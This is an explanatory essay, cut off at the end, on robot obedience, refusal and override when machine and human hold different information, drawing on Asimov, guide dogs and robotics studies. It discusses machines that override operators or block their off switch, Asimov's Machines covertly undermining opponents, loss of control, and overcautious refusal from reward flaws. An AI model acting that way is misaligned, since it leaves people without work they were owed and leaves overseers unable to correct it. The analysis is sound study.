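# Obedience and harm avoidance when a robot and a human have different information

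## When an order looks harmful to the machine and refusal looks harmful to the human

Many robots, vehicles and software agents take orders from people and also estimate for themselves whether an order is safe. Sometimes the machine has evidence that carrying out an order will hurt someone, while the person who gave it has evidence that leaving it undone will hurt someone. These are cases of *asymmetric information*, in which at least one of them has relevant information that the other lacks. Information that one side has and the other cannot observe is called *private information*. A machine that always obeys makes no use of its own information, while one that always acts on its own estimate ignores the human's and, if it is powerful enough, may also take away the human's ability to stop it.

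The plot of the science-fiction story "Little Lost Robot" (1947), which Asimov (1950) reprinted in *I, Robot*, depends on a disagreement of this kind. Robots in Asimov's fiction follow Three Laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself as far as the other two allow.

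Physicists at a research base on an asteroid sometimes have to work briefly in weak gamma radiation. They know the dose is tolerable, but the nearest robot rushes in to drag them out, and either the work stops or the radiation destroys the robot's brain. The staff argue that a man can safely stay in the field for half an hour, but the robots reply that he might forget and stay an hour. Sternly ordering the robots to keep out also fails, because obedience ranks below human safety. The government then has the manufacturer build a few robots whose First Law forbids harming a human being but no longer forbids allowing harm through inaction.

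Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, sees that the cut would let a robot harm a man. The robot could drop a heavy weight over him without breaking any law, because it would know that it was quick enough to catch the weight. It could then decide not to catch it.

Ranking harm avoidance above obedience did not help the base, and the inaction clause is only part of the problem. The Second Law gives way when an order conflicts with the First, but the laws don't specify whose estimate of the harm counts. In a later Asimov novel, *The Naked Sun*, a detective proposes rewording the First Law so that a robot may do nothing that *to its knowledge* will harm a human being. The decision then depends on what the robot knows, so a robot that lacks relevant information can decide wrongly.

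In a hypothetical chemical plant, an operator orders a robot to open a valve. The robot's detector shows gas around the valve, so opening it may injure a worker. The operator, in a control room, sees pressure rising in a tank that may burst if the valve stays shut. Both can cite the First Law, the robot for its ban on injuring people and the operator for its ban on letting them come to harm.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) start from the Three Laws and recall that roboticists in 2009 thought them impossible to program because they are in English. Language models removed that obstacle. The team at Google DeepMind generated lists of rules from images and hospital injury reports. With the best of these lists, a model's verdicts matched the benchmark's labels 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written rules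 or no rules. But each question describes the situation. Grasping a chainsaw is fine for a demolition robot and wrong for a butler robot clearing a dinner table, and the model learns from the question which robot it is. The score therefore doesn't show what a robot should do when its description of the scene differs from its supervisor's.

### What each side may know

"Little Lost Robot" contains three gaps in knowledge, each with its own remedy.

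One gap concerns facts about the world. A modified robot has hidden among sixty-two ordinary ones. To find it, Calvin sits under a falling weight with radiation between her and all sixty-three. Her colleague has told the robots that the radiation will be gamma rays, which would kill them before they reached her, but it is actually harmless infrared. Only the modified robot has learned enough physics at the base to tell the difference, and only it gets up. The ordinary robots have the full duty to rescue her, but they stay seated because they believe the false report. Better sensors or a true report would have closed this gap.

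The robot may also not know what the human wants. It is hiding because a tired physicist, Gerald Black, told it "Go lose yourself" and it obeyed literally, though he meant only that it should go away. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that purely explicit control is unsafe because a system that takes instructions literally can be led into unsafe behaviour. The robot would have had to ask Black what he meant, or infer it from how he usually behaves, because no sensor would have shown it.

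The remaining disagreement is about how reliable each side is. The robots accept the half-hour limit but doubt that the man will remember it. Black complains that the robots tell people when they think them wrong, although they know only what the staff taught them about the subject. He lost his temper while dismissing one robot's advice to repeat an abandoned experiment. A track record is the natural way to settle these doubts, and the base has one for the men, who have had two radiation accidents since the work began, neither fatal.

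All of these are differences in information rather than values. A rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine that each side could show the other everything it knows. If the disagreement would then disappear, it came from information; if not, the two sides want different things or weigh the same things differently. Many mathematical models of obedience exclude differences in values by assuming a *common payoff*, meaning that the machine and the human want the same outcome and differ only in what they know.

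The robots at the base do not meet that assumption. Perfect statistics on how often men forget the time would not have changed their decision, because they refuse to take any chance with a human life, while the physicists accept a small one for the sake of the work. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of disagreements over both values and information. A household robot that refuses to bring its alcoholic owner a beer can do so without knowing more than the owner. A medical robot that refuses a risky approach the surgeon thinks necessary is harder to classify. The surgeon may have noticed something the robot cannot sense, or may simply accept the same risk for a better result. The refusal looks the same in either case, but exchanging evidence will resolve the disagreement only if the surgeon and the robot have the same goals.

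### From complying to taking control

*Deference* means leaving the decision to the human, by obeying or by waiting for an answer. A machine that doubts an order can defer, or decline to, in several ways. The options in the valve case are listed below in order of force.

| Response | What the robot does | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Opens the valve | Order it shut again, too late for any gas already released |
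| Warn | Reports the gas and opens the valve | The same, with better information |
| Ask | Reports the gas and waits for an answer | Confirm the order or withdraw it |
| Delay | Waits ten minutes, then opens the valve unless the operator cancels | Cancel, or insist on opening it now |
| Refuse | Leaves the valve shut and reports that it has done so | Open it by hand or send someone else |
| Override | Locks the valve so that the operator cannot open it | Switch the robot off, then open the valve |
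| Disable human control | Locks the valve and blocks its own off switch | Nothing that works |

Responses milder than flat refusal can be more useful than they seem. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) simulates a robot that can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative, or refuse in one of four styles. Asking halves the noise in the robot's next estimate of the risk. People who rated written scenes trusted the robot most when it refused and offered another way, such as fetching a dolly for a crate too heavy to lift safely. Such an offer can end the conflict without settling who was right, because the crate still gets moved. The study also found that training methods that build in safety constraints made the simulated robots more robust but more prone to excessive caution.

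*Refusal* means not carrying out an order while the human stays free to get it done another way. *Override* means acting against or blocking a human decision so that it does not take effect. At Asimov's base, a robot refuses when it ignores the order to keep out of the gamma field, and it overrides a physicist's decision to be there when it drags him out. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) discusses a remotely operated robot that detects a hazard its operator is unaware of, and allows that the robot may override or modify the command to serve a shared goal. Override is more forceful than refusal, but circumstances can erase the difference. If gas keeps every human away from the valve and only the robot can reach it, the robot's refusal completely blocks the operator's decision. A delay can do the same if the tank bursts in the meantime.

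*Loss of control* is a further step, in which the human can no longer stop, correct or reverse what the machine does. The base never reaches this state, because its staff can clear the robots out of the area and have different robots built. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), by contrast, the Machines that run the world economy have generalised the First Law to protect humanity as a whole. They quietly damage the careers and companies of people who oppose them, and hide the reason so that nobody resists. Each act is minor, but the people in charge can no longer correct the Machines.

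*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader idea of control, the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control comes in levels, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. If a robot locks an operator out of one valve, the operator loses control of the valve but may still run the plant, provided the off switch works. So an override need not be a loss of control overall, though it could gradually become one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* uses the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active loss of control, where a system works against oversight, and passive loss, where its decisions grow too complex or opaque for people to oversee. Frequent overrides for reasons nobody can check would lead towards passive loss.

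Slavkovik and colleagues hold that a machine needs reasons to refuse an order, and that people must be able to overrule a refusal in at least some situations. They would let users overrule a refusal that protects only the user, and even one that rests on law or ethics, if they understand the violation and accept liability. They would not let users overrule a refusal that protects bystanders, since bystanders have not consented to the risk. That is reasonable when only the refusal protects bystanders, but much less so at the valve, where the rule gives the robot the final decision even though the operator also foresees harm to other people. An older procedure they describe, by the roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, also leaves out what the human might know. Before obeying, a robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, can do it now, and is obliged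 to by its role, and whether the act is permissible.

### The refusal threshold

How sure should a machine be before it refuses? Suppose the order is either bad or good. If it is bad, obeying costs H. If it is good, not carrying it out costs I, the *cost of inaction*. The other two outcomes cost nothing. Let p be the probability that the order is bad. Obeying then has an expected cost of p × H, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × I. Refusing is better when

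p × H > (1 − p) × I, which rearranges to p > I / (H + I).

The right-hand side is the *refusal threshold*. Medicine has long used the same formula. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates a model by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + benefit/harm). If refusal replaces treatment, the benefit is the damage avoided (H), the harm is the good left undone (I), and the two expressions are identical.

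If H = 10 and I = 40 for the valve (both numbers are invented), the threshold is 40/50, or 0.8. A robot that is 70% sure the order is bad should still obey, because the average harm is 7 if it obeys and 12 if it refuses. At 90% it should refuse, because the average harm is 9 if it obeys and 4 if it refuses.

The formula also explains what went wrong at Asimov's base. Robots there were ordered to keep out of the gamma field, and obeying would be bad if the man inside stayed too long. The full First Law gives that harm unlimited weight against any downside of disobeying, so the threshold falls to zero and the robot acts on any doubt at all. Cutting the inaction clause gives the same harm no weight, so the threshold rises to one and the robot stands by whatever happens. The physicists wanted something in between, which no ranking of laws could express. A fixed rule can hide a similar choice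 of weights. One of the simple policies that Kuzmenko and Shvai test refuses whenever estimated risk passes a set level, with one half as the default. As a refusal threshold, one half is right only if obeying a bad order is exactly as bad as refusing a good one.

H and I depend on who is judging as well as on the situation. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for how heavily a particular patient weighs the harms of treatment, so two patients with the same probability of disease can rightly choose differently. If the robot weighted injury from the gas at 20 instead of the operator's 10, its threshold would fall from 0.8 to about 0.67. At a probability of 0.75, the robot and the operator would then disagree even with identical information, because their values differ.

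### Counting the order as evidence

The robot that refused at 90% used its own detector and ignored the fact that the operator, who can see the pressure gauge, had given the order. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action (2017)* treats human guidance and oversight as information about what a robot should be pursuing, and the off-switch game, a model of a machine deciding whether to let a human shut it down, builds on a similar idea. An order can also carry information about the world.

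Suppose this operator gives such an order 90% of the time when it is good and 20% of the time when it is bad. In 100 cases with the same detector reading, opening the valve would be bad in 90 and good in 10. The operator gives the order in 18 of the 90 bad cases and 9 of the 10 good ones. Of these 27 orders, 18 are bad, so p falls from 0.9 to 18/27, or about 0.67. This is below the threshold of 0.8, so the robot should comply. The average loss is 6.7 if it obeys and 13.3 if it refuses.

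The order is still twice as likely to be bad as good, but obeying is still right because leaving a good order undone does four times as much harm as carrying out a bad one. With this operator, refusing would be right only if the detector alone put p above about 0.95. The operator's record matters just as much, since the robot would be right to refuse at the original reading if the operator gave the order on more than 40% of the bad occasions.

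The conclusion depends on the 90% and the 20% being correct *for occasions with this detector reading*. They can be wrong, for example, if the operator's evidence is not independent of the robot's. If the operator saw only a copy of the same gas reading and gave the order anyway, the order adds no evidence about whether the reading is right. Counting it would use the same evidence twice, so p should stay at 0.9.

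The other failure occurs when the operator has not seen what the robot saw. Operators withhold most bad orders because they can usually see what makes them bad. If a gas leak is invisible from the control room, the operator will give the order on 90% of the bad occasions, as on the good ones. Of 90 orders, 81 are then bad, p is again 0.9, and the robot should refuse. Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey a blind handler who orders them forward into traffic for the same reason. Not knowing the robot's reading does no harm if what the operator did see still separates good orders from bad.

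Warning the operator and asking for confirmation can help here. Suppose the robot reports the hidden leak and waits, and the operator then repeats the order in 80% of the good cases and 10% of the bad ones (invented figures again). Out of 100 orders, 90 of them bad, the operator repeats 9 bad ones and 8 good ones. A repeated order is bad with probability 9/17, or about 0.53, which is low enough that the robot should now comply. If it obeys repeated orders and drops the rest, the average harm is 1.7, against 4 for refusing outright and 9 for obeying at once. Asking is the best of the three if the wait itself adds less than 2.3 to the average harm, which may not be true when a tank is close to bursting.

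All of this treats an order as testimony, which many philosophers think misdescribes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a theoretical authority, such as a doctor whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something, from a practical authority, whose directives are reasons to act. On Joseph Raz's influential account, a legitimate directive replaces the subject's own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. In *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (2014), McMyler examines Linda Zagzebski's extension of this view to belief and doubts that reasons for belief can work the way Raz describes.

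At a detector reading of 0.9, the robot opens the valve whether it replaces its own evidence with the order or combines the two. At 0.99, the combined probability is about 0.96 and the robot should refuse, while a robot that replaces its evidence with the order still opens the valve. Critics of replacing the evidence object that ignoring the facts of a case cannot be rational. But combining evidence is only as good as the robot's figures for the operator's reliability. A robot that mistook the 20% for 50% would refuse orders it ought to obey, and it could not detect the error on its own.

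Raz allows exceptions in clear cases, and authority can also have a limited scope. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a manager's directives may override an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not cover dangerous or immoral acts. A human employee can often apply that limit easily. It is harder for the robot at the valve to apply, because the robot and the operator disagree about whether the dangerous act is opening the valve or leaving it shut.

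## Guide dogs and robots that refuse an unsafe order

A blind person at a street crossing cannot see the traffic, and the guide dog does not know where the person wants to go, so guide dog schools divide the work between them. According to Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), a lecture from one such school, the handler lines the pair up with the crossing, listens to the parallel traffic, finds out whether a light or a stop sign controls the junction, and says "Forward" at the safest moment. The dog has to avoid any moving car that threatens them, so it should stay where it is if a car is coming when it hears the order. Trainers call this *intelligent disobedience*. The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* gives another example, in which the dog refuses an order to step off a subway platform.

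### Refusing "Forward" at the kerb

Guide dogs learn to refuse commands only after they have learned to obey them. The Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes a programme in which a dog first masters walking in harness, stopping at kerbs and avoiding obstacles. Trainers then stage hazards, such as a car that reverses unexpectedly or a silent electric scooter that passes just as the handler says "Forward", and praise the dog if it waits. Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience* reports that trainers twenty or thirty years ago instead walked dogs into moving cars to teach them to stop, and that many dogs dropped out.

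Handlers have to keep practicing this skill with their dogs, and Pilot Dogs recommends a drill, preferably once on each walk. The handler waits at a quiet side road until a car approaches on the near side, then says "Forward" just before the car pulls in front of them. The handler leaves out the usual hand signal because it might alarm the driver into stopping. If the dog stays put, the handler praises it gently. If it starts to move, the handler pulls back on the harness handle and says "No, watch!" Once the road is clear, the handler gives the order again, with the hand signal, and they cross.

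A guide dog can become too cautious or too obedient. Some dogs become so wary during training that they "stick" at kerbs, and the school then stops the drill for a few days. Some handlers step into the street while still saying "Forward", or push the dog on with the harness. Their dogs learn that they no longer need to check for cars and that the handler wants instant obedience. Even a well-handled dog makes mistakes. Pilot Dogs warns that dogs don't know how dangerous vehicles are, so nobody can guarantee a correct response.

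The handler chooses the route, and the dog's refusal covers only the next few steps. When something blocks the whole pavement, the dog leads the handler right up to it so that the handler can feel what it is. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* explains that the dog should not make a right-angled turn without a command, because the handler needs to stay oriented. After a refusal at the kerb, the handler can wait and repeat the order, walk to another crossing, or accept help from a passer-by. Only if a car appears when they are already in the road may the dog briefly override the decision to go forward, by backing up and taking the handler with it.

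A guide dog at a kerb is right to refuse to cross on even a slight suspicion of danger, because a needless wait lasts only a few seconds, while missing a car can be fatal. The trade-off is harder for many of the robots that researchers model on guide dogs.

### From understanding an order to disobeying it

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, by the computer scientist Reuth Mirsky, sets out five steps a machine should follow before it disobeys. Suppose a blind person tells a robot guide to turn left. The robot starts from its standing goals, above all keeping the handler safe. It then works out what the handler currently wants, say to reach a pharmacy, and infers the route the handler has in mind. Next it checks that route against the errand and the standing goals. If it finds a conflict, it moves to what Mirsky calls mediation, where it can propose another route, ask a question or, if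 necessary, override the order.

A handler may order a turn that is safe but leads, several streets later, to a crossing the handler cannot manage safely. A guide dog would refuse only on reaching the crossing, but a robot that has recognised the handler's plan can suggest another route before the turn, when changing course is still easy.

Inferring the plan is also the step the robot is most likely to get wrong, because only the handler knows the plan. The handler may have arranged for a friend to wait at that crossing, which the robot could learn if it asked before overriding the order. Mirsky's steps don't specify how sure the robot must be before it interferes, or when it should ask rather than override.

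The steps come from earlier work on a robot that could replace a guide dog. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, compare them with the broader idea of "rebel agents", which includes machines that disobey by accident or for their own purposes. They count a refusal as intelligent disobedience only if it serves the human's goals. In one of their examples, a powered wheelchair slows down on a congested road while its driver keeps pressing the accelerator, even though there is no immediate danger. A guide dog's handler can find another way across if the dog refuses, but the driver depends on the wheelchair to move, so the wheelchair has overridden the driver.

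Mirsky also grades disobedience by how much autonomy a machine has.

| Level | Example of a machine | What disobedience means |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Factory arm repeating fixed movements | Nothing deliberate, though a fault can look like it |
| 1: support | Grammar checker that suggests corrections | Helping or interrupting without a request, while the user still decides |
| 2: occasional | Robot vacuum cleaner | Ignoring an order, as a guide dog does at the kerb |
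| 3: limited | Surgical robot that sutures alone but calls the surgeon if something goes wrong | Taking over for a time, as a guide dog does when it pulls away from an obstacle |
| 4: full, within constraints | Warehouse robot that supervisors can redirect | Breaking a constraint, such as leaving its fenced area to move explosives away from a fire |
| 5: full | Software that runs a farm | Rejecting its mission |

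A higher level does not always mean a more forceful act. At level 1, the machine is only supposed to offer support, yet one of Mirsky's examples is a grammar checker that overrides the user, correcting a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction.

Level 4 raises a more serious problem because the scale does not specify which constraints a robot may never break. The constraints at this level include both the fence and the supervisors' power to redirect the robot. Supervisors can still stop a robot that leaves its fenced area during a fire, but they may have lost control of one that ignores their order to stop. The scale treats both actions as breaking a constraint.

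As safeguards, Mirsky proposes that researchers begin with fully cooperative settings, where the human and the machine share objectives, and that human designers keep ultimate control over the machine's decision thresholds. But a designer sets a threshold long before the handler gives an order, and cannot know what the handler will know at that moment. After a refusal, the handler has a say only if the designer has provided for it.

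### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog's situation as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds after seeing the move. The leader, representing the handler, gives an order, and the follower obeys or disobeys it. An order may reach the goal, harm the leader, or do neither. The follower always knows which. The leader can recognise an order that reaches the goal but cannot tell a harmful order from a neutral one.

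| Order | If the follower obeys | If the follower disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | Leader +1, follower 0, game ends | Leader 0, follower −1, nothing changes |
| Harms the leader | Leader −1, follower −1, game ends | Leader 0, follower +1, nothing changes |
| Neutral | Leader 0, follower 0, they move on | Leader 0, follower −1, nothing changes |

The follower's penalty for obeying a harmful order appears only in the version of the game meant for training software agents.

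In the one-step game, the solution depends on whether any available order reaches the goal. If one does, the leader gives it and the follower obeys, because disobeying would cost the follower 1. The payoffs are 1 for the leader and 0 for the follower. If none does, the follower disobeys harmful orders and obeys neutral ones, and the leader gets 0 whatever the order. (One sentence in the paper has the follower disobey neutral orders when a goal-reaching order exists, but the formula beside it has the follower obey them, which fits the payoffs.)

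So whenever the leader can reach the goal in one step, best play involves no disobedience. The leader always recognises the orders that reach the goal, but a blind person may not. Someone whose pharmacy is across the road may say "Forward" believing that it leads straight there, when it leads into the path of a car. The game better fits a crossing in the middle of a journey, where "Forward" is either harmful or one more step on the way.

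Longer games can contain what Hornig and Mirsky call a *safety trap*, a set of states in which no order reaches the goal and every harmless order leads to another state in the set. For example, a courtyard's only exits might open onto a motorway. The handler can walk from bench to bench, but the dog refuses every order to go out, so the handler stays safe but never reaches the destination. The dog earns a point for each refusal. Because the game does not discount later payoffs, these points add up without limit, and the dog prefers being in the trap to being at the goal.

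Hornig and Mirsky argue that the leader can avoid such traps if a route to the goal exists. Once an order that reaches the goal is available, the leader can keep repeating it, and the follower loses a point for each refusal, so the follower does best to obey. Working backwards from there, they conclude that optimal play always reaches the goal in finite time if the goal can be reached.

The argument works for the last step but can fail at earlier ones. Suppose two of the three paths at a junction are harmful and the third leads to a place one step from the goal. The leader cannot tell them apart and picks one at random each time. On average, the follower refuses two harmful orders, earning 2 points, before the safe order comes up. If it then obeys, it earns nothing more. If it refuses the safe order too, it loses 1 point but gets another round worth 2 on average. A follower that refuses every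 order therefore averages a third of a point per order indefinitely, so its best policy is to keep the leader at the junction even though a safe path exists. Remembering past refusals doesn't help the leader if the follower has refused all three paths.

The problem comes from rewarding the follower for each harmful order it refuses. If the reward for refusing a harmful order were 0, and the penalties for obeying a harmful order and for refusing a safe one stayed at 1, the follower would still refuse harmful orders and obey safe ones, but it would gain nothing from delay. Dog trainers know that a dog may similarly start refusing to move on from kerbs if its handler keeps giving false orders and praising the refusals.

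### When refusing has a cost

The game's main assumption is that a refusal leaves everything as it was. A leader who waits in a safety trap for ever gets 0, the same as one who waits for a second. This assumption is nearly true for a handler on a pavement, but less true once the handler and dog are in the road. If the dog stops for a car halfway across, the lights may change before they reach the other side. Pilot Dogs therefore advises handlers to urge the dog on once the car has passed.

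The assumption fails completely for the robot at the chemical plant's valve, because the tank may burst while the robot refuses. Suppose opening the valve is certain to injure someone, and the tank will burst after the third refusal. The robot loses a point if it opens the valve and gains 3 points if it refuses three times. The explosion doesn't lower its score, because the rewards count only harm caused by obeying. A robot that learned from these rewards would refuse until the tank burst and would get the best possible score.

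Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real surroundings change and leave such cases to later work. Penalizing the follower for harm caused by refusing would be a first step, but the game would need other changes too. It treats all harm as equally severe, so it cannot represent an explosion as worse than an injury. The follower also knows for certain what each order will do, so it never has to weigh probabilities. The leader has no information that the follower lacks, whereas the operator at the valve can see a pressure gauge that the robot cannot. When both sides have private information, a refusal can be a mistake even if the follower is right about everything it can see.

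### Robots that refuse and listen to the answer

A robot can find out some of what the human knows by giving its reason for refusing. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, gave a Nao humanoid robot this ability. Before accepting an order, the robot makes five checks, covering know-how, physical ability, timing, social role and permissibility.

*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) shows why roles and norms matter. A robot that ignores roles will follow any stranger in the street who says "Please follow me", and one that ignores norms may rip a board off the neighbour's fence when a builder asks for one more plank.

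The robot adopts an order as its goal if its role obliges it to and no principle permits it to refuse. The demonstration has only one such principle, which permits the robot to refuse to do anything unsafe, meaning anything that might harm anyone, including the robot. The rules don't cover harm that might result from doing nothing. At the valve, the robot would refuse an order that might injure someone, however high the pressure.

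In their best-known demonstration, the Nao stands on a table and sits down and stands up on command. When the person tells it to walk forward, its sonar detects the edge, and it replies that it cannot because there is no support ahead. The person repeats the order, and the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. The robot says "Okay", and at the next order it walks off the table into the person's arms.

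Repeating the order did not change the Nao's answer, whereas for the robot at the valve, an order repeated after a warning was evidence that the operator had good grounds for it. The Nao changes its answer only when it learns a new fact. Here the person had known all along that they would catch the robot, and the promise to do so was an exception its rule about edges allowed. Ackerman's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* describes another demonstration, in which the person tells the robot to walk into a wall that the person knows isn't solid.

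The robot cannot check the promise. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, Briggs and Scheutz call it "credulous" and concede that a malicious person could have tricked it into walking off the table. The fall would have damaged only the robot. But if a robot accepted similar assurances about a hazard to other people, anyone willing to lie could override its caution.

Briggs and colleagues apply the same method to a case in which the human knows what harm inaction would cause. In Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), two engineers on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium but don't tell it that their lives depend on the errand. Caustic vapours surround the deposit, and the robot circles it, caught between a casual order and a strong drive to protect itself. In the rewritten version, the robot says it cannot fetch the selenium because the vapours may damage it. An engineer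 replies that they may die without it, and the robot goes ahead. Refusing works here because the engineer can supply the missing information in a few sentences, the robot believes it, and there is time to talk.

People sometimes give in to a robot's refusal without offering it more information. Briggs and Scheutz had people order a robot to knock down three towers of cans, one of which it had just "built". The robot obeyed every order from one group. With the other group, it protested when told to knock down its own tower, and by the third order it was kneeling and making a sobbing noise. Everyone in the first group had the robot's tower knocked down, but 12 of the 23 people in the second group left it standing. The protests contained no evidence of harm, so people giving in does not show that the robot was right.

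Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that asking for clarification of an unethical order, instead of rejecting it outright, can have a bad influence on the person who gave it and on bystanders. The valve robot did best to ask, but it disagreed with the operator about facts, which a question can help settle. When an order is plainly unethical, asking may suggest that the robot is willing to carry it out.

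A justified refusal can increase trust. In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) asked people to compare two warehouse robots in a written scenario. One obeyed an order to put down a pallet where it would block an emergency exit, and the other refused and explained why. The 55 people in the analysis rated the robot that refused as more trustworthy than the one that obeyed (3.75 out of 5, against 2.84), but somewhat less predictable. The refusal in the scenario was correct, and the study didn't test how people react to a robot that also refuses harmless orders. Briggs and Wasylyshyn suspect that such mistakes could make people trust it less than a robot that always obeys.

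### Refusals that a user may overrule

Slavkovik and colleagues propose that if the robot still refuses after the conversation, the reason for its refusal should determine who makes the final decision.

| Reason for refusing | May the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to others or the surroundings | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
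| The act is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficiency | In an emergency |

A machine that refuses an order because it is dangerous must provide a safety analysis, and a user who overrules the refusal must show the authority to do so. If the machine refuses on legal or ethical grounds, it and the user must also debate whether the refusal is justified.

The rule is hard to apply to the paper's example of a medical robot that refuses a surgeon's risky approach. The paper presents this as a case of danger to the user, but the user is the surgeon and the person in danger is the patient. If the patient counts as someone else, the rule does not allow the surgeon to overrule the robot.

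Suppose the robot calculates that the risky approach will kill 10 in 100 such patients. The surgeon has noticed something that the robot cannot detect, and knows that 40 in 100 will die without the risky approach. (The numbers are invented.) If the refusal stands, 30 more patients will die per 100 operations. If the surgeon can finish by hand, the refusal may only delay the operation. If only the robot's instruments can reach the site, the refusal overrides the surgeon's decision.

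The paper gives consent as its reason for protecting bystanders, and consent would be a better test than whether the person in danger is the user. It would distinguish a patient who agreed to a risky approach beforehand from a worker who happens to stand near an industrial robot. But it does not resolve the case of an unconscious patient in an emergency, who has agreed neither to the operation nor to going without it. The decision then has to depend on whether operating is more dangerous than not operating, and on whether the surgeon or the robot can judge that better.

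Slavkovik and colleagues give conflicting answers about whether a handler may overrule a robot guide dog. In their first example, the robot refuses to cross on a green light because a driver is running the red. In discussing their examples, they say the human should have no choice here, because obeying would lead directly to serious harm. Under their table, however, the handler may overrule the robot, because the danger is to the user. The stricter answer seems right if the handler does not believe there is a car, because someone who says "Forward" thinking the road is empty has not agreed to the risk of being hit.

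The table also lets whoever classifies a refusal decide whether it can be overruled. For example, a passenger who needs to get to hospital may order a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. The passenger may overrule the taxi if it objects that the turn is illegal, but not if it objects that the turn endangers other drivers. When the turn is both illegal and dangerous, the reason the taxi gives determines whether the passenger may overrule it.

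One of the paper's ideas is that a driverless car could refuse to let people drive at night if it had been in too many accidents after people took over at night. This would go further than refusing a single manoeuvre, because it would keep the human from taking control. Consulting the accident record is sensible, but if the car were wrong about the record or about that night's conditions, it would also be blocking the person who could correct it.

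### A nurse ordered to medicate an unwilling patient

How people judge a refusal also depends on who it affects. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, studied an order that would harm neither the person giving it nor the robot. In their story, set in a Finnish hospital in 2035, a patient refuses a medicine. The chief physician has told the nurse that the patient must have it, but the nurse knows from experience that it isn't absolutely necessary. In some versions the nurse is a robot and knows this from its database. The nurse either forces the patient to take the medicine or disobeys the physician and leaves the patient alone.

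An anthropologist first interviewed 30 people aged 69 to 97 who lived in nine care homes in southern Finland. They heard only the version in which a robot forces the medicine on the patient. Most reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost the power to decide. About two thirds held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible. They disagreed about whether a human nurse would have been better. Some thought it worse for a person to force the medicine on the patient knowingly, while others pointed out that a patient could at least ask a human nurse for reasons or sympathy.

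Four experiments followed. Each showed people one version of the story and asked them to rate the nurse's conduct on ten items, from 1 to 7. The paper reports a total of 2,150 people, but its sample sizes for the four experiments add up to 2,103 recruits, of whom 1,884 entered the analysis.

| People analysed | What varied besides the nurse and the decision | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | Nothing | A robot that forced the medicine scored about one point lower than a human who did |
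| 981 | Whether the nurse was competent | The robot again scored lower for forcing it, whether competent or not |
| 268 | Whether the patient was dead the next day | Same pattern, with lower ratings for all decisions if the patient died |
| 500 | Whether the supervising doctor was a human or an AI | Same pattern, with the highest approval for a robot that defied an AI doctor |

People generally preferred the nurse who refused, and they judged a robot more harshly than a human only when it used force. The one exception was when the story described a human nurse as incompetent, in which case people slightly preferred her to obey. That makes sense if a poor judge should defer to a better one, but people still preferred an incompetent robot to disobey. An additional study of 403 people, which varied how likeable the nurse was, found a similar difference.

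These results are weaker evidence for disobedient robots than they may appear. In the story, the robot respects the patient by defying the doctor, so the ratings cannot separate approval of one from approval of the other. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply prefer humane treatment. A robot that refuses the doctor also leaves another human in control, because using force would override the patient's decision. In the valve case, there is no other person whose decision the robot could follow.

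The experiments did not test harm from inaction either. In the version where the patient dies, the cause is a sudden illness that the story does not connect with the medicine. A harder test would have the patient die for lack of the drug, after the doctor had seen a danger that was missing from the robot's database. One 73-year-old resident said that a human nurse could at least have asked the doctor what the order meant, which the nurse in the story did not do.

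## A hospital ordering system that blocked doctors' prescriptions

In the nursing-robot experiments, no patient was harmed by going without the medicine that a nurse withheld. Missing a medicine can harm patients in a real hospital, and a randomised trial in Philadelphia ended early because of that risk. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) describes the trial, which tested software that blocked doctors from prescribing two particular drugs together. It ran at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals from August 2006 to February 2007.

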